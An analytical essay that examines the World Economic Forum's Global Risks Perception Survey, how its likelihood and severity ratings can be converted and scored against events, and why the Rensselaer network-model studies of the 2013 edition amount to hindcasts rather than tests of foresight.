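# How well expert global risk surveys have anticipated events, and what that means for surveys on AI risk

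## What global risk surveys ask, and of whom

In a global risk survey, an organisation asks people it considers well informed which large dangers worry them most, such as wars, epidemics, financial crashes, extreme weather or failures of technology. It averages the answers and publishes a ranking. The best-known example is the Global Risks Perception Survey, run by the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation behind the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. The Forum publishes the results each January in its Global Risks Report. There have been twenty-one editions, enough to compare the results with later events.

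Doing so is difficult because the Forum has changed its questions, scales and list of risks many times. Each edition is dated by the year of its January publication, but the Forum runs the survey in the late summer or autumn before, so the answers are already some months old when the edition comes out.

### Who answers

The World Economic Forum collected answers for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 22 September 2025. According to the report's technical appendix, the Forum received 1,564 responses and used 1,302. It excluded responses that contained only demographic details, those that took less than two minutes, and apparent duplicates. All 1,302 respondents picked a risk for the current year, but some then dropped out, leaving 1,105 who rated the severity of the risks and 738 who completed the questions on what to do about them.

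The World Economic Forum's respondents come from its own network. The appendix to the Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021) is more specific than most about who was invited: the Forum's "multistakeholder communities" (including the Global Shapers, its network for young people), the professional contacts of the report's advisory board, and members of the Institute of Risk Management. Of those who answered, 39% worked in business, 18% in academia and 16% in government; 46% lived in Europe and 73% were men. Economics was the most common field of expertise, at 26%, and environment the least common of the five named fields, at 8%.

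Every respondent may rate every risk on the list, so an economist can rate epidemics. "Expert" here therefore means something like "informed professional", and a rating for infectious disease is mostly the opinion of people who do not study it. The choice of respondents does seem to affect the ratings. Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers, surveyed scientists, and its *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021) found that they rated both likelihood and impact systematically higher than business and economic respondents did.

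Respondents also change between editions. Their average age was 55 in the 2012 edition and 43 in the next, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2013 by numbers* (2013). The appendix to the Forum's *Global Risks 2015* (2015) reports that only 43% of that edition's respondents had also answered the year before. Some of a risk's rise from one edition to the next may therefore come from different people answering. The appendices from 2021 to 2026 give the number of responses but not the number of invitations, so outsiders cannot calculate a response rate.

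### What counts as a global risk

From 2015 to 2021, the World Economic Forum defined a global risk roughly as an uncertain event or condition that could significantly harm several countries or industries within ten years. Its *Global Risks Report 2023* replaced this with an event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources", and the 2026 edition keeps that wording. Neither definition quantifies "significant", which makes it hard to tell whether a listed risk has occurred.

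The Forum draws up the list of risks, with input from workshops and its advisory board, and revises it nearly every year. The list had 25 risks in 2006, 50 in 2012 and 2013, 31 in 2014, and 33 in 2026. Respondents can usually write in a risk they think is missing, but they can rate only the risks on the list.

The Forum tends to add risks to its survey after they are already in the news. Twelve of the 35 risks in the 2021 edition were new, and the Forum attributed some of them to trends that COVID-19 had caused or made worse. The 2023 edition added "Cost of living crisis". This is a reasonable way to keep the questionnaire relevant, but it is less helpful for testing foresight, because the survey can't capture early warnings about a risk it lists only after the trouble has begun.

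Items also disappear from the list between editions. In the 2014 edition, respondents rated severe income disparity the most likely of all 31 risks. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2014* (2014) questioned in its closing pages whether income disparity was a risk, because a risk "has not happened yet" and the gap between rich and poor was already widening. The following year the Forum moved it to a separate list of trends, which respondents did not rate for likelihood. Inequality returned to the main list in the 2024 edition, paired with lack of economic opportunity, and got its own entry in 2025.

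The World Economic Forum's survey has a very short series of ratings for AI, because "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" became a separate risk only in the *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), whose survey ran in September and October 2023. No earlier rating covered AI alone. In 2015 AI was one example of the misuse of technologies, alongside 3D printing, geo-engineering and synthetic biology, and in 2021 it shared an entry with brain-computer interfaces and quantum computing.

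### From likelihood to severity

According to the Forum's 2014 account, the first editions relied on expert estimates of deaths and dollar losses where available, and the surveys in which respondents estimate likelihood and impact began in 2009. The 2026 edition slightly overstates the survey's age by describing it as two decades old.

Through the 2021 edition, the core questions asked how likely each risk was to occur in the next ten years and how bad its global impact would be if it did. The Forum averaged the answers to each question. The average for likelihood is a rating, not a probability, because a respondent who ticks 4 out of 5 has not committed to any particular percentage. In 2021 the Forum deliberately left the values between the extremes unlabeled to avoid steering respondents.

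The rating scales changed between editions. Oliver Wyman's *Global Risks 2013*, a summary by a consultancy that helped to produce the report, gives a scale of 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. The 2014 and 2015 editions used 1 to 7 for both, but the label for a likelihood of 7 changed from "almost certain" in 2014 to "very likely" in 2015. Zurich's *Global Risks Landscape 2017*, from an insurer that was also a partner, gives 1 to 7 for likelihood but 1 to 5 for impact. By 2021 both scales ran from 1 to 5. Differences in raw scores across these years therefore partly reflect changes to the questionnaire.

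The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* made a bigger change by dropping the likelihood question. Respondents instead chose nine risks and ranked them by the damage each could do over ten years, with nine points for first place, eight for second and so on. The Forum said it switched because people could rank risks with more confidence than they could score them. Since the 2023 edition, respondents have instead rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, both over the next two years and over the next ten.

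It is unclear what a severity rating measures. In 2021 respondents judged a risk's impact on the assumption that it had occurred. The current question drops that assumption and asks for the "likely impact (severity)" over a period. A respondent who thinks nuclear war would be the worst thing on the list but is very improbable could reasonably answer 7, because it would be terrible, or 2, because it probably will not happen. There is weak evidence that many respondents now discount for improbability. Weapons of mass destruction were among the highest-impact risks in the 2021 edition, but their nearest successor, "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards", is outside the top ten on both time horizons in 2026. The evidence is weak because the list of risks and the respondents also changed between the two editions.

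The survey no longer asks about ten-year likelihood, so its closest equivalent to a forecast is a question about the current year. The first recent version, in the 2023 edition, asked respondents to rank five of 14 preselected risks by how severe their impact would be in 2023. The 2024 edition introduced the current wording, asking which risks were "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale" that year. Respondents could pick up to five of 20 options, which included the release of a biological agent but not a natural epidemic. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) limits respondents to one risk from the full list. Shares from 2024 and 2025 are not comparable, because a risk gets far more votes when each respondent can pick up to five.

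| Edition | Survey taken | Responses used | Risks listed | How respondents rated the risks | Question about the nearer term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | October–November 2013 | over 700 | 31 | Likelihood and impact, 1–7, ten years | Five risks of highest concern, no period given |
| 2015 | mid-July to end of September 2014 | 896 | 28 | Likelihood and impact, 1–7, ten years | Five risks of most concern within 18 months |
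| 2021 | 8 September–23 October 2020 | 664 | 35 | Likelihood and impact, 1–5, ten years | When each risk will become a critical threat |
| 2022 | 8 September–12 October 2021 | 959 | 37 | Nine most severe, ranked, ten years | When each risk will become a critical threat |
| 2023 | 7 September–5 October 2022 | 1,249 | 32 | Severity, 1–7, two and ten years | Five of 14 risks, ranked by severity in 2023 |
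| 2024 | 4 September–9 October 2023 | 1,490 | 34 | Severity, 1–7, two and ten years | Up to five of 20 risks most likely to present a crisis in 2024 |
| 2025 | 2 September–18 October 2024 | 909 | 33 | Severity, 1–7, two and ten years | One of 33 risks most likely to present a crisis in 2025 |
| 2026 | 12 August–22 September 2025 | 1,302 | 33 | Severity, 1–7, two and ten years | One of 33 risks most likely to present a crisis in 2026 |

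In the 2026 edition, 18% of respondents chose "geoeconomic confrontation" (sanctions, tariffs and similar measures) in the current-year question, and 14% chose state-based armed conflict, which came second. Headlines about "the top risk of 2026" therefore refer to a risk that more than four in five respondents did not choose. A risk's ranking can also vary widely between questions. Adverse outcomes of AI received 4% of the choices for 2026 and ranked 30th of 33 for severity over two years, but 5th over ten years.

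### "It does not offer predictions"

In its preface to the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum states that the report "does not offer predictions" and instead sets out a range of possible futures, with the aim of preventing or managing them. A decent argument for this position is that a warning that works may prevent the event it warned about and then look like a false alarm. A ranking of worries might also be useful in itself, as the Forum argued in 2014 when it wrote that such a survey shows what most concerns different groups and might spur them to act together.

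However, the disclaimer does not fit the questionnaire well. Respondents who rate how likely a risk is to occur within ten years are making a forecast, though a vague one, and so are those who pick the risk most likely to present a crisis in 2026. In its summary of the method, a couple of pages after the preface, the Forum describes one part of the survey as asking respondents "to predict" how the risk landscape will evolve.

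Its publicity has gone further. The World Economic Forum headlined its press release for the 2014 edition *Worsening Wealth Gap Seen as Biggest Risk Facing the World in 2014* (2014), although the ratings had a ten-year horizon. The executive summary of the 2021 edition did something similar. Respondents had said when they thought each risk would become a critical threat, and the summary described the risks most often placed in the short term as the threats "most likely in the next two years". The preface also recalled that the report had "sounded the alarm" on pandemics in 2006. If that warning counts in the report's favour, the ratings from the years in between must also be included when judging its record.

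It is hard to see how a reader could use the ranking except as a forecast. A government deciding whether to stockpile masks or reinforce its power grid needs some view of what may happen, and a ranking of concerns is a useful guide to its spending only to the extent that those concerns match the actual danger.

### Why concern might not track danger

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When asked whether more English words start with K or have K as their third letter, most people say more start with K, because words are easier to search for by their first letter. In the kind of ordinary text Tversky and Kahneman had in mind, K is more common as the third letter. The heuristic usually works, since common things tend to be easy to recall, but it fails when something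 other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

Salience bias means giving a risk too much weight because it is vivid or much discussed. For example, a traveller who has seen footage of a plane crash might drive the length of a country instead of flying, even though driving is more dangerous.

Perceptions of risk also change with time. In the recency effect, people see a risk as larger after an event and smaller as the event recedes, by more than the event's evidence about future danger justifies. For example, a household might buy flood insurance the month after a flood and let it lapse four years later, though the river hasn't changed. But if a flood reveals that a dam is weaker than anyone thought, greater worry is correct and isn't part of the effect.

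A base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has occurred over a long period, helps separate the two cases. A German online flood map that the World Economic Forum described in 2015 sorts addresses by base rate. A house is under "medium threat" if a flood occurs there once every 10 to 50 years, which is a chance of roughly 2% to 10% in any one year. A wet spring may make residents more worried, but it does little to change that figure.

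In 2014 the World Economic Forum acknowledged that its survey data can lean towards "current headlines" and recent experience. It gave the example of a firm in Thailand that lost its building to fire during political unrest, moved to a site nearer the airport, and was then in a high-risk area when the floods of 2011 arrived. The record can show how strongly the ratings themselves lean towards recent events.

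### Other surveys

The Forum also runs an Executive Opinion Survey, whose results appear in the Global Risks Report. For the 2026 edition, it asked over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about threats to their own countries. The United Nations (2024) ran a survey with the same name as the Forum's Global Risks Perception Survey, and also asked how well the multilateral system can manage the risks. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asks foreign-policy experts each year to rate possible conflicts over the following twelve months. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers when AI will reach certain abilities and how bad the outcomes might be.

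## How to turn a survey rating into a claim that can be checked

A likelihood rating of 3.5 for "food crises" can't be right or wrong as it stands. It isn't a percentage, and nobody has specified how many people must go hungry for the crisis to count. Anyone who wants to check the rating has to supply what the questionnaire left out, roughly in this order:

1. Fix the wording of the risk, the period it covers, and a threshold for materialisation, meaning the point at which the risk counts as having occurred.
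2. Convert the rating to a probability, or keep it as a place in a ranking.
3. Record what happened for every risk on the list, including the risks where nothing happened.
4. Score the ratings against those outcomes.
5. Compare the result with a simple forecast that needs no experts.

Choices made in several of these steps can make a survey look more or less accurate, so a tester should settle the thresholds and the conversion before looking at outcomes. That isn't really possible for old editions, because testers already know the big events of the last twenty years. The next best thing is to try several thresholds and report all the results.

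### Deciding what counts

Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give accurate probabilities, use only "resolvable" questions, which have observable criteria and a deadline. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting research by the think tank fp21, gives the example of whether more than 100,000 people would die in the Russo-Ukrainian war in 2024. The question "What's going to happen in the war?" is not resolvable because it has neither criteria nor a deadline.

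Most entries in the Global Risks Perception Survey have no criteria for deciding whether the risk has materialised. The World Economic Forum came fairly close to providing them in *Global Risks 2009*, which listed only risks that could cause about US$10 billion of damage and affect at least three world regions. A tester can reuse these conditions as a threshold for whether a listed risk materialised. The damage threshold is low, since one bad hurricane can exceed it. If it were US$1 trillion, many of the same risks would almost never count as having materialised, and the same ratings would look far too high.

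British officials use a stricter method. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and estimate the chance that it will happen within five years, or within two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. In their scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill.

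The horizon should start when respondents answered. The Forum ran the survey for its 2013 edition in September 2012, so the ten-year horizon ended in September 2022, some months earlier than the cover date implies.

### What a rating of 3.5 might mean

The simplest way to convert a rating on a scale of 1 to 5 is to treat 1 as impossible, 5 as certain, and everything between as evenly spaced:

p = (L − 1) / 4

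Here L is the average likelihood rating and p is the probability. A rating of 3.5 becomes (3.5 − 1) / 4, or 62.5%, and each half-point on the scale adds 12.5 percentage points. Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, applied this formula to the 2013 edition before comparing the ratings with recorded events. On a scale of 1 to 7, such as the one Zurich gives for likelihood in 2017, the divisor is 6, so a rating of 3.5 becomes 41.7%.

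Respondents may not have meant their ratings as probabilities. Szymanski and colleagues concede that the link to probability was "not explicitly stated" in the survey, and there are several reasons to doubt that respondents assumed it.

The formula gives high probabilities when applied to the actual ratings. In the World Economic Forum's 2013 edition, the average likelihood ratings run from 2.59 for geomagnetic storms (solar eruptions that can damage power grids) to 4.22 for severe income disparity, which the formula turns into 40% and 81%. It makes 44 of the 50 risks more likely than not, and the probabilities add up to about 30 risks expected to occur within ten years. It seems more likely that many respondents used the middle of the scale to mean "could happen" than that they really expected so many of the risks to occur.

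The labels don't match a scale from 0% to 100% either. The 2013 scale ran from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". Intelligence Community Directive 203, which prescribes the words American intelligence analysts must use for uncertainty, defines "very unlikely" as 5–20% and "almost certain" as 95–99%.

People who do attach percentages to a five-point risk scale often space them very unevenly. In the British register, a score of 3 means a 1–5% chance, 4 means 5–25%, and 5 means anything above 25%. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that each step in the 2023 register is about five times as likely as the one below. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4, which the linear formula would convert to 75%.

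The Forum's 2009 chart used similar bands, with five likelihood columns running from "below 1%" to "above 20%" over ten years. In 2007, according to TerraDaily, the Forum had put a trillion-dollar collapse in asset prices at the lower end of 10–20%. That band is the fourth column in the 2009 chart, so numbering the columns and applying the formula would again give 75%. The chart shows that people working on the report once treated 20% over a decade as high. But the Forum's network drew it up, so we can't tell from it what the 2012 survey respondents had in mind.

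Averaging the ratings makes this worse. Suppose half the respondents answer 1, meaning a 0.1% chance, and half answer 5, meaning 50%. Their average probability is about 25%, but their average rating is 3, which on the British scale means 1–5%. The average rating corresponds to the average probability only if respondents treat each step on the scale as the same increase in probability.

The small margins of error in the 2013 edition measure how much an average rating might change with a different sample from the same community. They don't help determine what probability a rating represents, such as whether the pandemic average of 3.2 means 55% or 2%. The margin for that average is 0.06 points, or 1.5 percentage points under the conversion that gives 55%.

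The alternative is to use the ratings only to rank the risks. Niu, Moussawi and colleagues argue in *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018) that people often judge relative probabilities adequately but are less precise about absolute ones. The ranking stays the same under any conversion that gives higher-rated risks higher probabilities, so it avoids most of the problems above. However, it can't show whether respondents overestimated or underestimated the risks overall. A careful tester would use both methods and distrust any finding that holds only under the linear formula.

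### Scoring the ratings

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

The outcome o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A rating of 3.5, converted to 0.625, scores (0.625 − 1)² = 0.141 if the event occurs and (0.625 − 0)² = 0.391 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

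Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score "strictly proper" if, like this one, it gives the best expected result only to forecasters who state what they believe. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because someone who believes 60% can say 99% and expect the same score.

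Forecasts can be tested separately for calibration, which means that events given a 60% chance occur about 60% of the time. By the linear formula, the 2013 edition would be calibrated overall if about 30 of its 50 risks materialised by September 2022, regardless of which 30. But a forecaster who knew that 60% of listed risks usually occur could be calibrated by giving every risk 60%, which wouldn't help a government choose between flood defences and vaccines.

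Here is an invented survey of five risks, with outcomes for the decade before the survey and the decade after it. The persistence baseline is the forecast that the coming period will resemble the last one. Here, it assigns a probability of 100% to each risk that occurred in the decade before the survey and 0% to the rest.

| Invented risk | Rating | Converted | Last decade | This decade | Survey's score | Persistence's score |
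| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatwave kills over 10,000 people | 4.5 | 0.875 | Yes | Yes | 0.016 | 0 |
| Cyberattack cuts power to 10 million for a day | 4.0 | 0.750 | No | No | 0.563 | 0 |
| World grain price doubles within a year | 3.5 | 0.625 | Yes | Yes | 0.141 | 0 |
| Volcanic ash closes a continent's airspace for a week | 2.5 | 0.375 | No | Yes | 0.391 | 1 |
| Solar storm disables 100 satellites | 2.0 | 0.250 | No | No | 0.063 | 0 |
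| Average | | | | | 0.234 | 0.200 |

The survey does slightly better than answering 50% to everything, and slightly worse than persistence, which assumes that nothing changes. If the cyberattack had happened, the survey's average score would have improved to 0.134 and that of persistence would have worsened to 0.400. That one outcome would have reversed their ranking, so five risks are too few to support a conclusion. Persistence is hard to beat while the world stays the same, but it misses every change. A survey can do better by giving high ratings to events that did not happen last time but do happen this time.

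All-or-nothing persistence is a crude benchmark. Giving 90% to what happened last decade and 10% to the rest would score 0.170 on the table as printed, which is a harder standard for the survey to meet. A base rate is often better still, and fp21's review treats starting from one as a core rule of good forecasting. The base rate has to cover the same length of time as the forecast. For example, a 2% chance each year comes to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, over ten years.

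Rank correlation measures how well the order of the ratings matches the order of the outcomes, from −1 for a perfect reversal to 1 for a perfect match. It is 0.29 for the risks in the table, where the highest possible value is 0.87 because yes-or-no outcomes produce many ties. A simpler measure compares each risk that occurred with each one that didn't. The risk that occurred had the higher rating in four of the six pairs, while guessing would get three right on average.

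Counting hits and false alarms requires a cut-off. If any rating above 3 counts as a warning, the survey has two hits (heat and grain), one false alarm (the cyberattack) and one miss (the ash). Lowering the cut-off to 2.4 turns the miss into a hit without adding a false alarm, so it is better to choose the cut-off before the outcomes are known. In the real 2013 ratings, a cut-off of 3 would make 44 of the 50 risks warnings, so almost any listed risk that occurred would have counted as a hit. Counting only the ten highest-rated risks as warnings is a fairer test.

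### Checking only the disasters

Journalists usually review forecasts by looking up who predicted a disaster after it happens. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can favour the worse forecaster. The paper uses 10,000 simulated outcomes to compare a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to each of those forecasts. The extremist's mean squared error was much higher over all the outcomes (6.96 against 0.67) but lower over the most extreme 5% (1.61 against 2.12).

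Checking forecasts only after catastrophes favors people who always predict catastrophe. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that nobody evaluates the forecast if the predicted disaster doesn't happen, so forecasters face no penalty for exaggerating. Even specialists make this mistake. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* (2026), some recent studies of weather models evaluated only the forecasts issued when an extreme event occurred. Studies also defined "extreme" differently, some as a high percentile and others as a record-breaking value, which makes their results hard to compare.

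The remedy is to group risks by their rating instead of by whether they occurred. For a risk survey, that means counting how many of an edition's ten highest-rated risks occurred, then doing the same for the ten lowest. Looking up the rating of one famous disaster can show that the survey missed it, but not whether the survey is good overall.

### Where scoring breaks down

Some risks were already happening when respondents rated them. The five likeliest risks in the 2013 edition were severe income disparity, chronic fiscal imbalances, rising greenhouse gas emissions, water supply crises and mismanagement of population ageing, most of which are ongoing conditions rather than events. If the tester counts income disparity as having occurred, its rating converts to a probability of 0.805 and scores an excellent 0.038. The persistence baseline scores a perfect 0 on the same item, which shows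 that a good score here takes no foresight. The British government took continuing problems such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance out of its main register and now assesses them by a separate method. A tester can likewise score such risks separately, or test for a change, such as whether the richest tenth's share of income rises by two percentage points. But respondents did not rate that change, so the result would be only suggestive.

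Renaming and merging risks also breaks the series. Niu and colleagues traced the Forum's entries from 2013 to 2017 and had to group items that are not very alike. They matched "irremediable pollution" and "rising greenhouse gas emissions" with the later "man-made environmental catastrophes". "Unmanageable inflation or deflation" was one risk in 2013 and two in 2015. Each edition's ratings can still be tested using that edition's wording. Some comparisons across a merger or split are also possible, because the chance of "inflation or deflation" must be at least as high as the chance of either alone, and no higher than the two added together. If the combined risk were rated lower than one of its parts, that would show that respondents had changed their minds, that different people had responded, or that they weren't treating the scale as probability. Smaller changes in a rating after a risk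 is renamed don't support any conclusion.

Severity ratings, which the Forum has used since it dropped the likelihood question, can't be given a Brier score, because they either contain no probability or mix one with damage in unknown proportions. A tester can use rank correlation to compare the severity ranking with actual deaths or losses over the horizon. For a two-year ranking, that test is fair only if respondents lowered their ratings for unlikely events, rather than simply judging how bad something like nuclear war would be. Vote shares from the current-year question are not probabilities either. If every respondent thought that a trade war had a 30% chance of causing a crisis and an armed conflict 25%, all of them would pick the trade war, giving it a 100% share. A tester can still check whether the most-chosen risks caused crises more often than the rest.

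Rare events provide little evidence for scoring forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a solar storm a 10% chance over the decade and another gives it 50%. A storm would favour the second forecaster by five to one, while a decade without one would favour the first by 1.8 to one (0.9 to 0.5). But if the forecasts were 1% and 5%, a decade without a storm would favour the lower one by only 1.04 to one, which is almost no evidence. Pooling many risks helps, though less than their number suggests, because one war can bring an energy shock, a food crisis and mass migration together. Pooling editions of a survey helps even less, because the horizons of consecutive ten-year surveys share nine years, so a single event can count as a hit for ten editions.

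Finally, a warning may prevent the predicted event. Marketing researchers have studied a version of this, called influential forecasting, where a forecast affects the outcome. Niu and colleagues write that risks leave the Forum's list when governments and industry respond and the danger declines.

A tester can limit the use of prevention as an excuse for false alarms. Prevention often reduces the harm without making the hazard less likely. In 2009 the World Economic Forum noted that better building standards and warnings had cut deaths from cyclones, while the likelihood of cyclones had stayed the same. If the claim is about a storm of a given strength rather than a death toll, prevention hardly affects the score. Where prevention could have affected the score, there should be evidence of it, such as money spent or rules changed after the warning and before the expected harm. If testers don't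 require such evidence, anyone can excuse a false alarm by saying the warning worked. Prevention can't excuse a missed event, where a risk that respondents rated low went on to happen.

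## What happens when the ratings are tested against recorded events

Only one research group seems to have compared the Forum's ratings with a systematic record of events. Szymanski and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute compared the average likelihood ratings for the 50 risks in the 2013 edition with a history they compiled for each risk. They searched news, magazine and academic articles, websites and Wikipedia for events from January 2000 to December 2012, and marked each risk as active or inactive in each of the 156 months, which gave them 7,800 data points. They concluded that the average ratings are "excellent estimates" of the probability that each risk occurs within ten years.

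That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports, mainly because nearly all the events happened before the respondents gave their ratings. The method is still worth examining in detail because it shows what information the ratings contain.

### How the model works

Szymanski and colleagues compare the risks to houses in a city. Some houses catch fire on their own and others catch fire from a burning neighbour, but the time it takes to rebuild a house doesn't depend on its neighbours. In the model, three things can happen to a risk in any month:

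1. If it is inactive, it can start by itself.
2. If it is inactive, any active risk connected to it can set it off.
3. If it is active, it can continue for another month or end.

The connections come from the survey, which asked respondents to name three to ten pairs of strongly connected risks. The model has 515 connections, so the average risk is connected to about 21 others.

All three probabilities depend on the risk's rating. With p as the rating converted to a probability by the linear formula, the monthly chances are:

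chance of starting by itself = 1 − (1 − p)^α

chance that one particular active neighbour sets it off = 1 − (1 − p)^β

chance of continuing = 1 − (1 − p)^γ

α, β and γ have the same values for every risk. Szymanski and colleagues chose the values that made the recorded history most probable, which were 0.365, 0.14 and 427 with time measured in decades. Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point*, give the monthly equivalents as 0.00304, 0.00117 and 3.56.

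For example, "vulnerability to pandemics" had a rating of 3.20, so p is 0.55. In a month when it is inactive, it has a 0.24% chance of starting by itself, plus about 0.09% for each active risk connected to it. Once active, it has a 94% chance of continuing for another month, so it lasts about 17 months on average. Severe income disparity, with a rating of 4.22, has a 99.7% chance of continuing from one month to the next, so it lasts about 28 years on average.

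Szymanski and colleagues tested whether the ratings and connections help by fitting simpler models to the same history. They compared the models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the recorded events. Values closer to zero are better, and each unit closer means the model assigns those events about 2.7 times the probability.

| Model | Log-likelihood |
| --- | --- |
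| Ratings and connections | −415.6 |
| Ratings only, with α fitted to the history | about −420.1 |
| Ratings only, with α set to 1 | about −420.1 |
| Ratings ignored, so that every risk behaves alike | about −437.1 |

The recorded history is about 90 times as probable under a model that includes the connections as under one that leaves them out. It is about 24 million times as probable under a model that uses only the ratings as under one that ignores the ratings.

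The phrase "excellent estimates" comes from the third model. Without connections, the best-fitting value of α per decade is 0.91, but the model fits almost as well if α is exactly 1, in which case the chance that an inactive risk starts within ten years equals p. A rating of 3.20 would then mean a 55% chance over ten years, which seemed implausible from the labels on the scale.

### Why the fit is not a forecast

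When respondents gave their ratings in September 2012, 152 of the 156 months used to test those ratings had already passed. Respondents were rating the coming decade, but the researchers compared their answers with the previous one. The study is therefore a hindcast, a test of ratings against earlier events. A respondent who had no idea what would happen next, but remembered which problems had been in the news most since 2000, would have done very well.

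Szymanski and colleagues also argue that the good fit confirms the quality of both datasets, because mistakes in either would have made the relationship between them more complicated. That argument holds only if mistakes in one dataset are independent of mistakes in the other. Respondents and researchers both learned about many of these events from the news, so a risk that journalists exaggerated could get both a high rating and a long record of activity, and the datasets would agree even though both were wrong.

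The ratings aren't noise, because respondents' rough sense of what had been happening matched a record that other people compiled. Past frequency is often a good guide to the future, but anyone can get it from the record without a survey.

It is also unclear how much of the ratings' advantage comes from anticipating the start of events. The 2017 paper by Niu and colleagues reports that most risks in the 2013 data were continually active or continually dormant. The model uses the rating to set how long an active risk lasts, so the ratings get credit when chronic problems continue. An ordinary active risk with a 98% chance of continuing each month has only a 4% chance of lasting through the whole record. For income disparity, the model's monthly figure is 99.7%, which raises that chance to 63%. A few such risks could account for a good part of that factor of 24 million.

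The conversion from ratings to ten-year probabilities isn't very precise either. Judging from the fitted values, the record probably contains only about 40 occasions when a risk became active. That leaves α uncertain by roughly 30% in either direction, so a rating that converts to 55% could mean anything from about 40% to 60%.

The evidence for the connections is weaker than the evidence for the ratings. Szymanski and colleagues refitted the model ten times, each time randomly shifting every rating within one standard deviation. The best log-likelihood changed by up to 1%, or about 4 units. They describe this change as small, but it is nearly as large as the 4.5-unit improvement from adding the connections.

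### What counted as an event

The original paper doesn't list the thresholds for marking a risk as active. Niu and colleagues published many of them in 2018, when they extended the record to the end of 2016. Some are demanding. A terrorist attack had to kill 100 people, kill 20 children or injure 300 people. Others are surprisingly easy to meet:

- Inflation counted as active when it exceeded 2% in major economies such as the United States and the European Union. Their central banks aim for about 2%.
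- They recorded hurricane seasons as extreme weather, from May to December every year.
- Failure to adapt to climate change required only US$1 billion of damage.
- State collapse included every coup attempt.
- The bursting of the American housing bubble was active when the average new house cost more than US$280,000, which identifies months when prices were high rather than months when they fell.

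If the 2013 study used similar thresholds, they help explain why the converted ratings looked accurate even though they were so high. In the fitted model, about 14 of the 50 risks are active in an average month. Stricter thresholds would have produced fewer starts and a lower α, and the ratings would have looked like overestimates. For example, "unmanageable inflation" would never have been active between 2000 and 2012 if it had required 8% inflation in the United States or the euro area.

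The 7,800 data points also represent fewer than 7,800 separate measurements, because Niu and colleagues used one figure for all twelve months where only annual figures existed, such as for corruption or deforestation. They don't explain why they chose particular cut-offs, such as 7.5% for American unemployment and 9.5% for European, so a reader can't tell whether they tuned the cut-offs to get a good fit.

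### What the later papers add

The Rensselaer group later trusted the ratings more for comparing risks than for estimating absolute probabilities, and a 2018 sensitivity test by Niu and colleagues supports that view. Lowering every converted rating by 10% had little effect on how often the model's risks were active in the long run, but cutting all the recorded activity by 10% did. How often risks were active overall therefore depended mostly on the historical record, and the ratings determined which risks were more active than others.

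The parameters also changed between editions. The monthly value of α was 0.00528 for the 2017 edition, 1.7 times the value for 2013, so the same converted rating implied a much higher chance of a risk starting by itself. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because the list of risks and the rating scale had changed and the researchers had relabelled the events. Still, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that a given rating stands for a fixed probability.

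By 2018 the group had four years of events from after the 2013 survey, but they refitted the model for each edition instead of scoring the original ratings against those events. They also simulated the twelve months after the end of the record, but compared those simulations only with other simulations. There is one hint that the 2013 ratings may have anticipated events poorly, because economic risks dominated the model based on that edition, yet most of the economic events in the record had ended by 2014.

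In *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports*, Niu, Korniss and Szymanski (2019) tested the connections between risks instead of the ratings. They searched more than 50,000 Wikipedia news summaries covering 2000 to 2014 and found about 2,000 relevant to the 29 risks in the 2016 edition. They linked two risks when events from the same news story fell under both. For example, a hurricane that led Cuba to evacuate its coast linked extreme weather with involuntary migration.

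Survey respondents linked 170 pairs of risks, and 121 of those pairs were also linked in the Wikipedia data. Niu and colleagues call the two networks surprisingly similar, but Wikipedia linked 224 of the 406 possible pairs, so 170 pairs chosen at random would have matched about 94 times. Wikipedia linked 71% of the pairs that respondents had linked and 44% of the others, so respondents did know something about which problems occur together. This is another hindcast, though, because the news stories were older than the survey.

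### Scoring the 2013 edition against the next ten years

The missing test is to score the World Economic Forum's 2013 ratings against later events. The small version below uses the average likelihood ratings published in the 2013 edition. It covers the ten years from October 2012 to September 2022, and the persistence baseline uses the ten years before that.

The table uses the highest-rated and lowest-rated risk in each of the survey's five categories, because choosing ten risks freely would make it easy to get any desired result. This rule skips eleven risks that describe an ongoing condition or are too vague for a clear threshold: income disparity, fiscal imbalances, greenhouse gas emissions, failure of climate change adaptation, corruption, global governance failure, water supply crises, population ageing, religious fanaticism, backlash against globalization and the consequences of nanotechnology.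 Some of these exclusions are debatable. Water crises, for instance, can be events, but the Forum defined them as a decline in fresh water combined with growing competition for it.

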